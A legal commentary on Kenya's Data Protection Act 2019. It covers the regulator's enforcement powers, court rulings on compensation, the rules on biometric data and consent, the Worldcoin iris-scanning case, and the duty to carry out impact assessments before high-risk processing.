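# Kenya's Data Protection Act 2019: Rules on Biometric Data and Automated Decisions

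## The Act, its regulator and how its rules are enforced

Kenya's Data Protection Act 2019 (Cap. 411C, "the Act"), in force since 25 November 2019, is the country's general law on personal information. It governs what companies, public bodies and individuals may do with data about living people, gives those people rights over it, and establishes a regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), to enforce the rules. The Act treats fingerprints, iris scans and other biometric data as sensitive, requires a written risk assessment before high-risk processing, restricts transfers of data abroad, and gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made by a machine alone.

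The Act's long title, as it stands in Kenya Law's *Data Protection Act* (2019), links it to two parts of the right to privacy in Article 31 of the Constitution. Article 31(c) protects people from having to reveal information about their family or private affairs unnecessarily, and Article 31(d) protects the privacy of their communications. A judge can therefore treat a breach of the Act as a breach of the Constitution too, as Justice Aburili did at paragraph 172 of the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). That case concerned Worldcoin, a project that offered Kenyans cryptocurrency for scans of their irises.

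Much of the detail is in regulations and guidelines rather than in the Act itself. The Cabinet Secretary responsible for information technology makes regulations under section 71. The two most important sets, both from 2021, are the Data Protection (General) Regulations ("the General Regulations"), which cover consent, automated decisions, risk assessments and transfers, and the Data Protection (Complaints Handling Procedure and Enforcement) Regulations ("the Enforcement Regulations"). Regulations are binding, but section 71(3)(b) allows the Cabinet Secretary to make them only to bring the Act's own provisions into effect. The ODPC also publishes guidelines, which carry less weight.

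### Whom and what the Act covers

Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, called the data subject. Processing covers nearly anything one can do with that data, from collection and storage to disclosure and destruction. A data controller decides why and how to process the data, and a data processor handles it on the controller's behalf (section 2). If a bank hires a cloud company to store its customers' records, the bank is the controller and the cloud company is the processor. A processor that departs from the controller's instructions counts as a controller for that processing (section 42(3)).

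The Act applies to controllers and processors established or ordinarily resident in Kenya who process data while in the country. It also applies to those based elsewhere who process the data of people located in Kenya (section 4(b)). A firm in California that scans faces in Nairobi therefore falls under the Act even if it has no Kenyan office. In the Worldcoin case, the foreign companies argued that nobody had obtained leave to serve court papers on them abroad. The court rejected this argument because they had agents in Kenya and had taken part in the proceedings through Nairobi lawyers without protest (paragraphs 144 to 158). A company with no agents or lawyers in the country would be harder to bring before a court.

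Section 25 sets out eight principles. Controllers and processors must respect the data subject's right to privacy and process data lawfully, fairly and transparently. They must collect data for explicit, specified purposes, collect no more than those purposes require, and not reuse it in ways that conflict with them. They must keep the data accurate and store it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. Anyone who asks for information about family or private affairs must give a valid explanation (section 25(e)), which echoes Article 31(c). Data may leave Kenya only with proof of adequate safeguards or the data subject's consent (section 25(h)).

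Processing also needs a lawful basis under section 30. Consent is one. Without it, the processing must be necessary for a purpose on a closed list:

- a contract with the data subject, or steps the data subject asks for before signing one
- a legal obligation on the controller
- somebody's vital interests
- a task in the public interest or under official authority
- any task of a public authority
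- other public functions that a person exercises in the public interest
- legitimate interests, unless the harm to the data subject makes the processing unwarranted
- historical, statistical, journalistic, artistic or scientific work

The state can usually rely on one of the three public-function grounds in section 30. A controller that processes personal data without a lawful basis commits an offence (section 30(3)). Section 30 sets no penalty, so the general one applies: a fine of up to KSh 3 million, up to ten years in prison, or both (section 73(1)). Processing sensitive personal data, including biometric data, requires more than a section 30 basis.

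Section 51(2) exempts three kinds of processing from most of the Act's requirements: purely personal or household activity, disclosures that a law or court order requires, and processing "necessary for national security or public interest". The last exemption could be very wide because section 2 defines neither term. Public interest is also a lawful basis for processing under section 30, so it can either justify processing under the Act or exempt processing from most of it.

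The exemptions are limited in two ways. The processing must be necessary, and under section 51(1) an exempt body must still comply with the principles on lawful processing, minimal collection, data quality and security. The section does not list purpose limitation, retention limits or the rule on transfers abroad. A broad reading of "lawful processing" might include some of these, but the text is unclear on this point.

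### The regulator and the path of a complaint

The Data Commissioner heads the ODPC and must act independently (section 8(3)). The Public Service Commission puts forward three names, the President nominates one and the National Assembly must approve the nominee (section 6). The Commissioner serves a single six-year term (section 7(2)). Capital FM's *Kenya: Parliament Approves Lydia Sitieinei's Appointment As Data Commissioner* (2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that Parliament had approved Lydia Chelagat Sitienei to succeed Immaculate Kassait.

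A data subject can complain orally or in writing, and the ODPC must investigate and conclude the matter within ninety days (section 56). It can summon people, demand documents and take sworn statements (section 57), and search premises with a court warrant (section 60). It can also open an investigation without a complaint (section 9(1)(a)). Under the Enforcement Regulations, the ODPC notifies the respondent and, after the investigation, issues a written decision called a determination.

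The 90-day limit is tight. In the ODPC's *Antonate Aiko vs Good Times* (2026), the ODPC received the complaint on 19 December 2025 and notified the respondents on 16 February 2026, so 59 of the 90 days had passed before they could answer. This is only one case, but such delays are unsurprising given the caseload. allAfrica's *Kenya: ODPC Issues 184 Compensation Orders to Data Protection Complainants* (2026) reports a total of 9,061 complaints by January 2026. The ODPC had resolved 84 cases through alternative dispute resolution and issued roughly one compensation order for every fifty complaints.

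If the ODPC finds a breach of the Act, it can serve an enforcement notice (section 58). The notice must identify the provision breached, specify the steps needed to fix the breach, allow at least twenty-one days to take them and state any right of appeal. Failing to comply without reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by a fine of up to KSh 5 million, up to two years in prison, or both.

The ODPC can also impose fines. Before issuing a penalty notice, it must consider the factors in section 62(2), including the gravity of the failure, whether it was intentional, the kinds of data involved and any earlier failures. Section 63 caps the fine at KSh 5 million or, for an undertaking (in effect, a business), 1% of the previous year's turnover, "whichever is lower".

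Section 63 caps a fine at KSh 5 million or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. The most the ODPC could fine a hypothetical small lender with a turnover of KSh 20 million is therefore KSh 200,000. For a hypothetical technology company with a turnover of KSh 1 trillion, the maximum is KSh 5 million, which the company takes in every three minutes or less. If Parliament had written "higher" instead of "lower", that company's maximum would be KSh 10 billion, 2,000 times as much. The maximum stops rising once turnover reaches KSh 500 million. The cap applies to "an infringement of a provision", so the ODPC could arguably fine a firm several times for breaching several provisions, but even ten maximum fines would total KSh 50 million, or 0.005% of the technology company's turnover.

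The fine probably threatens a large firm less than the ODPC's other powers do. The ODPC can stop a product with an enforcement notice. It can also cancel a firm's registration (section 22), and a firm that has to register may not process personal data without being registered (section 18).

A person against whom the ODPC takes administrative action may appeal to the High Court (section 64). This wording more clearly covers a company that has received a penalty notice than a complainant whose complaint has failed.

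### Who decides on compensation

Section 65 entitles anyone who suffers damage, including distress, from a breach of the Act to compensation from the controller or processor. It sets no cap. allAfrica's *Kenya: Liquid Telecom Ordered to Pay Sh700,000 for Breaching Data Privacy Laws* (2025) reports a November 2025 case in which the ODPC ordered the company to pay Sh700,000 to a single complainant whose data it had recorded and processed without consent. Eight awards of that size would exceed the maximum fine, so a company holding data on hundreds of thousands of Kenyans could owe far more in compensation than in fines.

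But section 65 does not specify who decides whether damage occurred or how much compensation is due. The ODPC has been deciding both questions under the Enforcement Regulations, and two High Court judges have considered its powers.

In the first case, *Arunda v Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*, an advocate named Harry Stephen Arunda asked the court to strike down section 56 of the Act and regulation 14(5) of the Enforcement Regulations. He argued that deciding whether someone has violated a constitutional right, and awarding compensation for it, is judicial work that Articles 23(1) and 165(3)(b) of the Constitution reserve for the High Court. Justice Bahati Mwamuye dismissed the petition on 12 August 2025.

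According to the law firm Oraro's summary, *High Court Affirms Extent of ODPC's Powers and Jurisdiction*, the judge held that both provisions confer administrative and regulatory functions and that the High Court keeps its supervisory role through section 64. MZIZI Africa's case digest, *Harry Stephen Arunda vs Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*, adds that Arunda had neither complained to the ODPC first nor sought an exemption from doing so, and that this also counted against him.

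*Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award* (Rijo, 2026) describes the second case, in which a clinic patient, identified in the judgment as G.W., undressed for an ultrasound in May 2023 and then noticed a camera pointing at the examination table. The ODPC ordered the clinic to pay her KSh 1.25 million and remove the camera. On 12 November 2026, in *Nutrihealth Solutions Limited v G.W.*, Justice W.F. Andayi set the award aside because the ODPC had decided the complaint without a hearing. The order to remove the camera stands, and the complaint returns to the ODPC on 21 January 2027.

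Justice Andayi also went further than the appeal required. According to Rijo, the judge observed that the Act does not expressly empower the Data Commissioner to decide whether a person has suffered damage, and that the power to order compensation comes from a 2021 regulation. Justice Andayi left the validity of that regulation to a separate judicial review or constitutional petition, where the Attorney General could be heard.

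The two judgments do not necessarily conflict, because the constitution can allow a regulator to hold a power that the statute does not give it. Arunda's argument was about the separation of powers, and whether a regulator may do this kind of work at all. The narrower doubt in *Nutrihealth* is whether Parliament gave this regulator this particular job.

The ODPC can reply that *Arunda* was itself a constitutional petition, that the Attorney General was a party, and that the court upheld regulation 14(5). It can also point to section 9(1)(g), which lets it undertake "any activity necessary" for its functions. But the *Nutrihealth* doubt still looks serious, because section 71(3)(b) limits regulations to giving effect to the Act, and a section that only creates an entitlement to damages is a weak basis for a power to award them.

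Other judges have heard challenges to ODPC awards as ordinary appeals. In June 2025 Justice A.C. Mrima set aside a determination against the laboratory company Metropolis Star Lab. According to MZIZI Africa, he did so because the ODPC had not shared its investigation reports and had skipped mandatory alternative dispute resolution. CM Advocates' *Legal Boundaries of Data Commissioner's Enforcement Powers* (2025) treats the decision as a landmark on fair procedure. Business Daily's *Moja Expressway loses appeal in use of former employee's image* reports that the court upheld an award of KSh 500,000 to a man whose picture the toll-road operator had kept using in its promotional material.

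The regulation stands, and the ODPC can keep making awards, until someone brings the case that Justice Andayi described. If a court struck the regulation down, data subjects would keep their right to compensation under section 65 but would probably have to sue to get it.

### Organisations that go straight to court

Arunda lost partly because he went to court without first going to the ODPC. Three months earlier, the five organisations that challenged Worldcoin had won even though they had not gone to the ODPC first either. The companies had objected that section 9(2) of the Fair Administrative Action Act requires people to exhaust other remedies before seeking judicial review, and that the organisations had no standing because they were not data subjects.

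The High Court of Kenya accepted that the organisations were not data subjects, but held that they therefore had no remedy to exhaust under section 56. That section opens the complaints procedure to data subjects, who are natural persons (paragraphs 116 to 126). The organisations had standing under Articles 22 and 258 of the Constitution, which allow anyone to sue in the public interest (paragraphs 127 to 139). The ODPC supported them on this point.

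The court's reading of section 56 is not the only possible one, because section 8(1)(f) has the ODPC receive complaints "by any person" and section 9(1)(a) provides for investigations on a complaint by "a data subject or a third party". Oddly, under the ruling, a person whose iris a company scanned must ordinarily start at the ODPC, while a campaign group with no data at stake can go directly to a judge who can halt the whole operation.

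### How far the AI Guidance Note binds

In July 2026 the ODPC published its *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* ("the AI Guidance Note"), which applies the Act to each stage of an AI system's life, from design to disposal. Its legal basis is section 74(1)(a), which allows the Data Commissioner to issue guidelines and codes of practice. The AI Guidance Note describes itself as a "minimum standard" (part 2.3) and uses "shall" throughout, but its requirements do not have the force of statute. The ODPC can issue an enforcement notice or a fine only for a failure to comply with the Act (sections 58 and 62), so a company that ignores the guidance is in legal trouble only if it has also breached the Act or the regulations. The guidance does show how the ODPC will interpret the Act and the regulations when it receives a complaint, and most companies will find it cheaper to follow the guidance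 than to dispute it.

The Act and the ODPC's guidance differ on data protection officers (DPOs), the staff who advise an organisation on compliance. Section 24(1) provides that a controller or processor "may" appoint one. In part 9 of the AI Guidance Note, a table of high-risk uses lists "DPO mandatory" for facial, fingerprint and voice recognition. Yet the table's introduction makes the officer's involvement "subject to Section 24", and part 7.4 calls an appointment only "strongly advisable". The ODPC cannot make an appointment mandatory through a guideline, so a firm that uses face recognition without a DPO does not breach section 24, though the ODPC may show it little leniency if something else goes wrong.

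## Biometric data: what counts, when it may be used and what makes consent valid

Section 2 of the Act, as published by Kenya Law, defines biometric data as personal data "resulting from specific technical processing based on physical, physiological or behavioural characterisation". Its six examples are blood typing, fingerprinting, DNA analysis, earlobe geometry, retinal scanning and voice recognition. The list omits faces and irises, but the word "including" leaves it open, and the High Court treated both as biometric in the Worldcoin case (paragraph 173).

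The ODPC's AI Guidance Note has a narrower definition. It covers only data that "allows or confirms the unique identification" of a person.

Suppose an employer keeps a photograph of each worker on file. The photograph is probably not biometric data under either definition, because nobody has measured anything in it. If the employer uses face-recognition software to turn the face into a string of numbers, called a template, a computer can match it against other faces. The template is biometric data under both definitions. If the software makes no template and only estimates how old or tired each worker looks, section 2 seems to cover the estimate, because it comes from technical processing of a physical characteristic. The estimate falls outside the AI Guidance Note's definition, because many people look the same age or equally tired.

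The Act's wider definition should prevail, since a guideline cannot narrow a statute. The inclusion of blood typing also suggests that Parliament did not intend to require uniqueness, because millions of people share each blood group. Section 47 lets the Data Commissioner add categories of sensitive data but not remove them. A plain photograph may still be sensitive even if it is not biometric data, because the definition of sensitive data in section 2 also covers data revealing race, ethnic origin or health.

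### Grounds for using sensitive data

Section 44 prohibits the processing of sensitive data unless the principles in section 25 apply to it. This adds little, because those principles apply to all personal data anyway. Section 45 then lists the "permitted grounds":

- a non-profit body with a political, philosophical, religious or trade union aim processes data about its members or regular contacts, and does not disclose it outside without their consent
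- the data subject has manifestly made the data public
- the processing is necessary for a legal claim
- it is necessary for carrying out the obligations, or exercising specific rights, of the controller or the data subject
- it is necessary to protect somebody's vital interests when the data subject cannot consent

The list does not include consent. If the list is exhaustive, a bank could not let a willing customer log in by voice unless some right or obligation made this necessary.

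Parliament probably did not intend that. Section 45 provides that sensitive data "may be processed" on these grounds, whereas section 46 provides that health data "may only be processed" by certain people. Also, the vital-interests ground applies only to people who cannot consent, which makes most sense if consent would otherwise be enough.

In September 2022, the ODPC told Worldcoin's developer that relying on legitimate interests was inconsistent with both section 30 and section 45. It thereby rejected the view that section 45 merely adds options to those in section 30. On that view, a company could process fingerprints on any section 30 basis, including its own legitimate interests, and section 45 would have almost no effect. Paragraph 47 of the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) summarises the ODPC's letter.

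The most workable reading is that a controller always needs a section 30 basis, and also needs a section 45 ground unless that basis is consent. This fits part 7.5 of the AI Guidance Note, which requires "explicit consent or another specific legal basis" for sensitive data. ("Explicit" adds little, because section 2 already requires consent to be express.) The reading also fits the Worldcoin judgment, in which Justice Aburili tested the users' consent under the general rules. Her order bars consent obtained by offering cryptocurrency, which implies that properly obtained consent could be enough.

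She did not discuss the gap in section 45, though, so another judge could still treat the list as closed. It is also unclear how broadly the ground for "obligations" and "specific rights" applies. A public body might argue that it covers everything the body does under statute, but a court might limit it to duties that a particular law specifies.

### What makes consent valid

A controller that relies on consent must prove that the person gave it (section 32(1)). Under section 2, consent must be express, unequivocal, free, specific and informed, and given through a statement or a clear affirmative action.

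Regulation 4 of *The Data Protection (General) Regulations* (Laws of Kenya, 2022) sets out what a controller must tell people before seeking their consent. The controller must say who it is, what data it collects and the purpose of each operation. It must also explain whether it will share the data or use it for automated decisions, what risks a transfer abroad may carry, that people can withdraw consent, and what happens if they agree or refuse. It can give this information in writing, orally, or by audio or video message.

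Under regulation 4(4), consent is not free if:

- the controller infers it from a failure to object
- the controller presents it as a non-negotiable term
- the person cannot refuse or withdraw without detriment
- the controller merges several purposes without seeking consent for each
- the person's intention is ambiguous

A gym can therefore probably rely on consent if it lets members choose between a fingerprint reader and a card, but probably not if it requires fingerprints for entry.

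The Act is less strict than regulation 4(4), under which consent is not free if it is a non-negotiable term. Under section 32(4) of the Act, making a service conditional on unnecessary data is one factor in deciding whether consent was free. Part 5.1 of the AI Guidance Note is stricter than both, ruling out consent whenever access to a service depends on it or there is a significant imbalance of power, as between employer and employee.

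People can withdraw consent at any time, though earlier processing stays lawful (section 32(2) and (3)). They can then request erasure, and the controller has fourteen days to respond (regulation 12). For a child, a parent or guardian must consent (section 33).

### How Worldcoin collected iris scans

Tools for Humanity, two companies, one American and one German, developed Worldcoin as a global identity and financial network. Its device, the Orb, scanned people's irises and faces to verify that they were human. According to the High Court of Kenya's *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner v Tools for Humanity Corporation (Worldcoin)* (2024), marketing agents recruited people in shopping malls and at public events, helped them download the app and then scanned them with the Orb. Each person was offered 25 of the project's cryptocurrency tokens, which the organisations that later sued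 estimated were worth about KSh 7,000 (USD 50). Government investigators found that some staff had accepted the terms and conditions on users' behalf (paragraph 72 of the 2025 judgment).

The ODPC learned of the project in March 2022. On 23 June it directed the company to restrict processing until 60 days had passed or the company had provided a clear lawful basis, "whichever is later". The company replied in July that it had stopped Orb sign-ups, but it refused to block its app and called the delay disproportionate. On 14 September its lawyers wrote that it would go ahead with processing sensitive data.

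The words "whichever is later" come from the 2024 ruling. By 14 September, 83 days had passed, so the directive would already have expired without those words. The 2025 judgment omits them but still describes the lawyers' email as "utter defiance".

The ODPC was not consistent either. Its certificate registering the German company as a data controller is dated 15 September 2022, one day after the email. It registered the American company in April 2023 and six weeks later ordered both companies to stop collecting sensitive data.

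Worldcoin registered over 350,000 people in Kenya within a week of its launch, a quarter of its customers worldwide, according to *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University. Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Declares Worldcoin’s Activities Illegal, Orders Biometric Data Deletion* reports that thousands of people went to a Nairobi convention centre to have their eyes and faces scanned.

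The government suspended Worldcoin on 2 August 2023. The ODPC said the payment "borders on inducement" (JURIST, *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns*, 2023). On 14 August a judge froze the data already collected. The ODPC cancelled the registrations on 5 September and served an enforcement notice the next day. In a determination, it also held both companies responsible for breaches of the Act (JURIST, *Office of Data Protection Commissioner finds WorldCoin violated data protection regulations*, 2023).

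In January 2024 Justice Kanyi Kimondo ordered the companies to preserve the data while investigations continued. He doubted that users had given fully informed consent. He also criticised the regulator, the ODPC, for registering the companies without proper diligence, and called its late cancellation "a poor stratagem to cover-up the negligence" (paragraph 27).

### What the High Court decided in 2025

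The Katiba Institute, a constitutional rights organisation, and four other groups asked the High Court to stop the project and order the data destroyed. The companies replied that people had joined voluntarily and with full information, and that nobody had exchanged ordinary money for personal data. They had also told the ODPC that face images were not sensitive data. Their Kenyan agent, Platinum De Plus, argued that it had only done marketing and that users could withdraw consent and delete their data.

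Justice Aburili ruled against them on 5 May 2025, finding that the consent was "neither free, specific, nor informed" (paragraph 179).

She held that for consent to be informed, people must understand what data a company collects, why, how it will use and share the data, what the risks are, and that they can withdraw (paragraph 182). Worldcoin's disclosures were vague, and agents had often accepted the terms for users (paragraph 181).

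The consent was not specific because the companies had relied on one consent for many uses (paragraph 191). The ODPC had shown the court a form with a single consent for comparing identifiers, improving algorithms, training AI models on iris images, detecting human users and training personnel (paragraph 77). Users who wanted to prove they were human therefore also had to agree to have their iris images used to train AI models.

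On whether consent was freely given, the judge reasoned that the tokens could be "an irresistible incentive", especially for vulnerable people who did not know their rights (paragraph 186). She called the scheme an attempt to get around informed consent by "luring desperate and poor Kenyans" (paragraph 190).

The court quashed the decision to collect the data. It prohibited the companies from using the Orb to collect or process biometric data without an adequate impact assessment, or with consent obtained through the cryptocurrency. It also gave them seven days to erase what they had collected, under the ODPC's supervision (paragraph 207).

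The ODPC confirmed the deletion in a notice dated 20 January 2026, according to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026). The notice came more than eight months after the court's deadline, though the companies may have erased the data earlier. The Katiba Institute commended the ODPC for ensuring full compliance. There seem to be no reports of an appeal.

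The order covers the biometric data but does not mention any AI models the companies may have trained on it. Under part 6.4 of the AI Guidance Note, published a year later, a company that cannot technically erase personal data from a trained model must document why and take other steps to reduce the harm.

The ban is also conditional, since the judgment does not prevent Tools for Humanity from returning to Kenya if it registers the remaining companies, assesses the risks properly and obtains valid consent. The company had announced in June 2024 that it would resume work there after prosecutors closed their case, Kenyans.co.ke reports.

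### Whether a company may pay for biometric data

Some of the judge's reasoning would rule out any payment for consent. At paragraph 186 she concluded that consent was not free because people might feel they had to agree to get the reward, which is true of every reward. The prohibition order likewise makes no exception for companies that pay in tokens but give clear explanations. The organisations that sued made a related argument from regulation 4(4), that users could not refuse or withdraw consent without detriment because they would lose the tokens.

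The rest of the judge's reasoning is narrower, and the outcome did not depend on a general rule against payment. The judge stressed that users were vulnerable, that the offer did not adequately address the risks, and that incentives "without adequate transparency" could compromise consent (paragraphs 186 to 189). The consent would have been invalid even if Worldcoin had paid nobody, because agents accepted terms for users and a single form covered several purposes.

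The narrow reading is probably better. Section 37 of the Act allows companies to use personal data commercially with express consent, so Parliament did not ban all trade in personal data. Missing out on a bonus is also different from suffering a detriment, because a person who refuses is no worse off than before. The ODPC's own enforcement notice also supports this reading, since the four steps that the 2024 ruling quotes from it concern how the companies sought consent and who operated users' phones, and none is to stop payment (paragraph 10).

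Suppose a university pays volunteers KSh 1,000 each to record their voices for a speech study. It explains the risks, asks for separate consent to each use and lets people keep the money if they withdraw. If challenged, the volunteers' consent would probably be found valid. A start-up that offers people in a queue a week's wages and gives them two minutes to read a form should expect the consent it obtains to be found invalid.

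Companies will not get much more certainty soon. The organisations asked the court to order official guidelines on the commercial use of data, but Justice Aburili declined because the ODPC was already working on legislation. Section 37(3) provides only that the Cabinet Secretary "may" issue such guidelines.

### Collecting no more than the purpose requires

Even with valid consent, personal data must be "limited to what is necessary" for its purpose (section 25(d)). Section 41 makes this principle, called data minimisation, a design duty. By default, a system must process only the data needed for each specific purpose, taking into account how much it collects, how long it stores the data and who can access it.

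The best-known Kenyan example is *Nubian Rights Forum v Attorney General*, a January 2020 High Court decision on a new national identity register. Parliament had amended the registration law in 2018 to let the state collect DNA and GPS coordinates along with details such as fingerprints. The three judges held that collecting DNA and GPS coordinates was intrusive and unnecessary, and struck down that part of the amendment. They let the rest of the register go ahead on condition that the government first put a proper regulatory framework in place.

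The judges relied mainly on the constitutional right to privacy because the Act was only two months old, but the test under the Act is much the same. Each item of data needs its own justification. Fingerprints and DNA can both confirm a person's identity, but DNA also reveals health risks and family ties, which an identity register does not need.

The state's current digital identity scheme, Maisha Namba, had reached 1.7 million cards by July 2026 (Diarra, 2026, *Kenya’s Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards*). Regulation 3 exempts civil registration entities, which have their own 2020 regulations, from the General Regulations. This exemption probably covers the bodies that run Maisha Namba. If so, regulation 4 does not bind them, but section 25(d) of the Act still does.

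The ODPC applied similar reasoning to Worldcoin in September 2022, when it objected that less intrusive methods could achieve the same objective as the iris scans. The company answered that it already minimised intrusion, partly through zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it (paragraph 55). The court did not need to resolve this dispute because the consent was invalid regardless.

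The same objection applies to employers who want workers to clock in by fingerprint. Under the AI Guidance Note, an employer using AI for this should not rely on consent, given the imbalance of power. It would need another basis in section 30 and probably a ground in section 45, most of which require the processing to be necessary. That is difficult to show if a swipe card would be enough. An employer that has a real problem with workers clocking in for absent colleagues has a better case, particularly if it stores only fingerprint templates and deletes them when workers leave.

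### Live biometric surveillance

Part 9 of the AI Guidance Note prohibits "real-time biometric surveillance absent specific legal authority". An example would be a street camera system that checks people's faces against a watchlist as they walk past. The same part requires specific statutory authority and independent oversight for AI in law enforcement.

No section of the Act contains this prohibition, so the ODPC would have to enforce it through the general rules. Those rules already come close to a ban for private companies. A shopping centre cannot obtain express consent from everyone who walks in, and section 45 has no obvious ground for scanning them all. Regulation 6, which the centre might cite, lists facial recognition among the ways to collect data indirectly, but it also requires the centre to inform each person within fourteen days, and the centre does not know who most of them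 are.

The police are treated differently because section 51(2) exempts processing that is "necessary" for national security or public interest. If scanning a crowd meets that test, most of the Act does not apply, and a guideline cannot change that. The AI Guidance Note also does not define "specific legal authority", so the police could argue that their general powers to prevent crime are enough. The word "specific" suggests that the ODPC would want a law that expressly covers biometric surveillance.

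## Impact assessments before processing and limits on sending data abroad

A company that has valid consent and collects no more data than it needs must still assess any high-risk processing in writing before starting it, and must meet extra conditions before sending personal data out of Kenya.

### When an assessment is necessary and what goes into it

Section 31(1) of the Act requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) where processing is "likely to result in high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The controller or processor must carry it out before the processing begins. Under section 31(2), it must include:

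- a systematic description of the planned processing and its purposes, including any legitimate interest the organisation relies on
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate
- an assessment of the risks to data subjects' rights and freedoms
- the safeguards and security measures that will address those risks and demonstrate compliance with the Act

The General Regulations include an optional template for impact assessments. One of its questions is whether the organisation could achieve the same outcome without processing personal data.

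The Act does not define "high risk", but regulation 49(1), as printed in the Laws of Kenya, lists ten kinds of processing that qualify. Most concern scale or method, such as large-scale monitoring of public places, combining datasets from different sources, or using new technology. Two depend on the kind of data: biometric or genetic data (regulation 49(1)(c)), and sensitive data or data about children or vulnerable groups (regulation 49(1)(e)). Neither has a minimum size, so even a gym with one fingerprint reader needs a DPIA.

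Regulation 49(1)(e) may cover more than its drafters intended. Sensitive data includes marital status and the names of a person's spouse, parents and children, so almost any employer with next-of-kin records would need a DPIA for its staff files. An employer could reply that regulations may only give effect to the Act, and that an ordinary staff file is not likely to put anyone at high risk. That argument is much weaker if the file contains fingerprints, because people cannot change them after a leak.

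The ODPC's AI Guidance Note requires a DPIA for all seven uses in its table of high-risk AI (part 9): credit scoring, health diagnostics, biometric recognition, employment screening, education, generative AI and law enforcement. A bank that uses face recognition to log customers in therefore needs a DPIA, as does a recruiter that filters applicants with AI. The assessment must cover risks such as discriminatory outputs, the re-identification of anonymous data, and wrong or unexplainable decisions (part 7.3).

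Companies that follow the AI Guidance Note's timetable could breach section 31. Part 8 places "Full DPIA completion" at stage 4, testing before deployment, but companies collect training data at stage 2 and train the model at stage 3. If a company trains a face-recognition model on images of real customers, high-risk processing begins before stage 4. To comply with section 31, the company should assess the training before it collects any of those images.

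Skipping a required DPIA is also a crime, at least under the text of the Act. Section 31 sets no specific penalty, but the general penalty in section 73(1) applies to anyone who "otherwise contravenes this Act".

### The sixty-day wait

An organisation must consult the Data Commissioner before processing if its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) indicates a high risk (section 31(3)). Under section 31(5), reports "shall be submitted sixty days prior to the processing of data". It is unclear whether this deadline applies to every DPIA or only to those that require consultation.

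Section 31(5) lists no exceptions, but the ODPC seems to take the narrower view. Under the checklist in Annex 1 of the AI Guidance Note, organisations document the assessment and "retain it for inspection", but the checklist does not mention submitting it. A firm that handles biometric data should probably submit its report anyway, because a guideline cannot waive a section of the Act.

An organisation that submits the report may start processing if the ODPC does not respond within sixty days, and the report then counts as approved (regulation 52(3)). The Act does not mention approval. This approval covers only the report, so it would not make invalid consent valid, and the ODPC can still audit the organisation later (regulation 53).

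The ODPC has no clear power to reject a DPIA. It can give written advice (regulation 51(3)) and make recommendations (regulation 52(2)). It can also serve an enforcement notice on a person who "has failed, or is failing" to comply with the Act (section 58(1)), but a firm still waiting to start processing may not yet be in breach. However, section 58(2)(a) refers to provisions "likely to be" contravened, which gives the ODPC an argument for acting before a breach occurs.

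### The Huduma card

The state was the defendant in an early test of section 31. In March 2019, eight months before the Act came into force, it collected personal and biometric data across the country for the identity register later at issue in *Nubian Rights Forum*. On 18 November 2020, two days after the Data Commissioner took office, the government announced that it would issue a new identity card, the Huduma card, based on the register, although it had not carried out a DPIA.

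The Katiba Institute and Yash Pal Ghai, who had registered for the scheme, challenged the rollout in the High Court of Kenya in *Republic v Joe Mucheru* (2021). The government replied that it had finished collecting the data before the Act existed, and that section 31 imposed a new duty that could not apply retrospectively (paragraphs 79 to 83).

The Data Commissioner sided with the government and also argued that the applicants should have used the Act's complaints procedure before going to court. Justice Jairus Ngaah found her positions inconsistent because she relied on some sections of the Act while denying that section 31 applied (paragraphs 84 to 88).

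The judge held that section 31 applied retrospectively. The Act gives effect to the right to privacy in Article 31 of the Constitution, which already bound the state when it collected the data. In his view, section 31 therefore added nothing to the state's existing obligations (paragraphs 99 to 107). He also relied on *Nubian Rights Forum*, which had held that the Act covered the register's data (paragraphs 111 and 112).

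The judge quashed the decision to roll out the cards and ordered the government to conduct a DPIA before processing the data and issuing the cards (paragraph 119). He declined to prohibit the rollout because it was unclear whether it was still under way and the other two orders made a prohibition largely redundant. Ghai's own claim failed because, as a data subject, he should have complained to the Data Commissioner first. The applicants had not asked for the data to be erased, and the judge did not order it.

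The result seems right, but the judge did not need to apply the Act retrospectively to reach it. The government planned to use the data for the cards a year after the Act came into force, and section 31 could have applied to that use alone.

The broader ruling is hard to apply literally, because a bank that recorded its customers' voices in 2015 without a DPIA would have breached a section that Parliament enacted four years later. A later court might confine the ruling to organisations that still hold or use old data, but that could still include a company with an old biometric database.

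A court also halted the state's next digital identity scheme, Maisha Namba, but lifted the order in August 2024, and the scheme has since gone ahead. If the bodies that run it are exempt from the General Regulations, the list of high-risk processing in regulation 49 does not apply to them, and they cannot use the rule that treats silence as approval. Section 31 has no such exemption, so they still need a DPIA if their processing is likely to create a high risk.

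### Worldcoin's assessment

In the Worldcoin case, the companies told the High Court of Kenya that they had submitted a DPIA in June 2022 and updated it in September 2023 (paragraph 29). Their Kenyan agent, Platinum De Plus, argued that no DPIA was necessary. The ODPC replied that the companies had never produced an adequate one (paragraph 61).

Justice Aburili agreed with the ODPC but gave almost no reasons. She found clear evidence that the companies "failed to conduct" a DPIA (paragraph 178), but did not discuss the document they had filed. Her order also forbids processing based on an "inadequate" DPIA, but she did not explain what would make one adequate.

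The ODPC did not offer a test either. It argued that the DPIA fell short of regulation 49 (paragraph 169), but that regulation only lists the processing that requires a DPIA. Section 31(2) lists the required contents, and the judge did not compare them with what the companies had submitted.

The dates support part of the finding more firmly. The ODPC discovered in March 2022 that the American company was already collecting sensitive data from people in Kenya, so the DPIA of June 2022 came too late for that collection. The September 2023 update came after the government had suspended the project. But the first DPIA preceded the mass sign-ups of mid-2023 by about a year, so the question for those sign-ups was whether its contents were adequate.

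The best available guidance is the ODPC's list of objections to the document, summarised at paragraph 43:

- the contractual relationships were unclear
- the companies cited legal duties to identify their customers without enough detail about those duties or the laws behind them
- they had not defined the legitimate interest they relied on
- the consent to transfers abroad was of doubtful validity

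These objections concern the project's legal basis and who was responsible for what. A company that explains its encryption in detail but cannot name the law it claims to follow should expect the same response.

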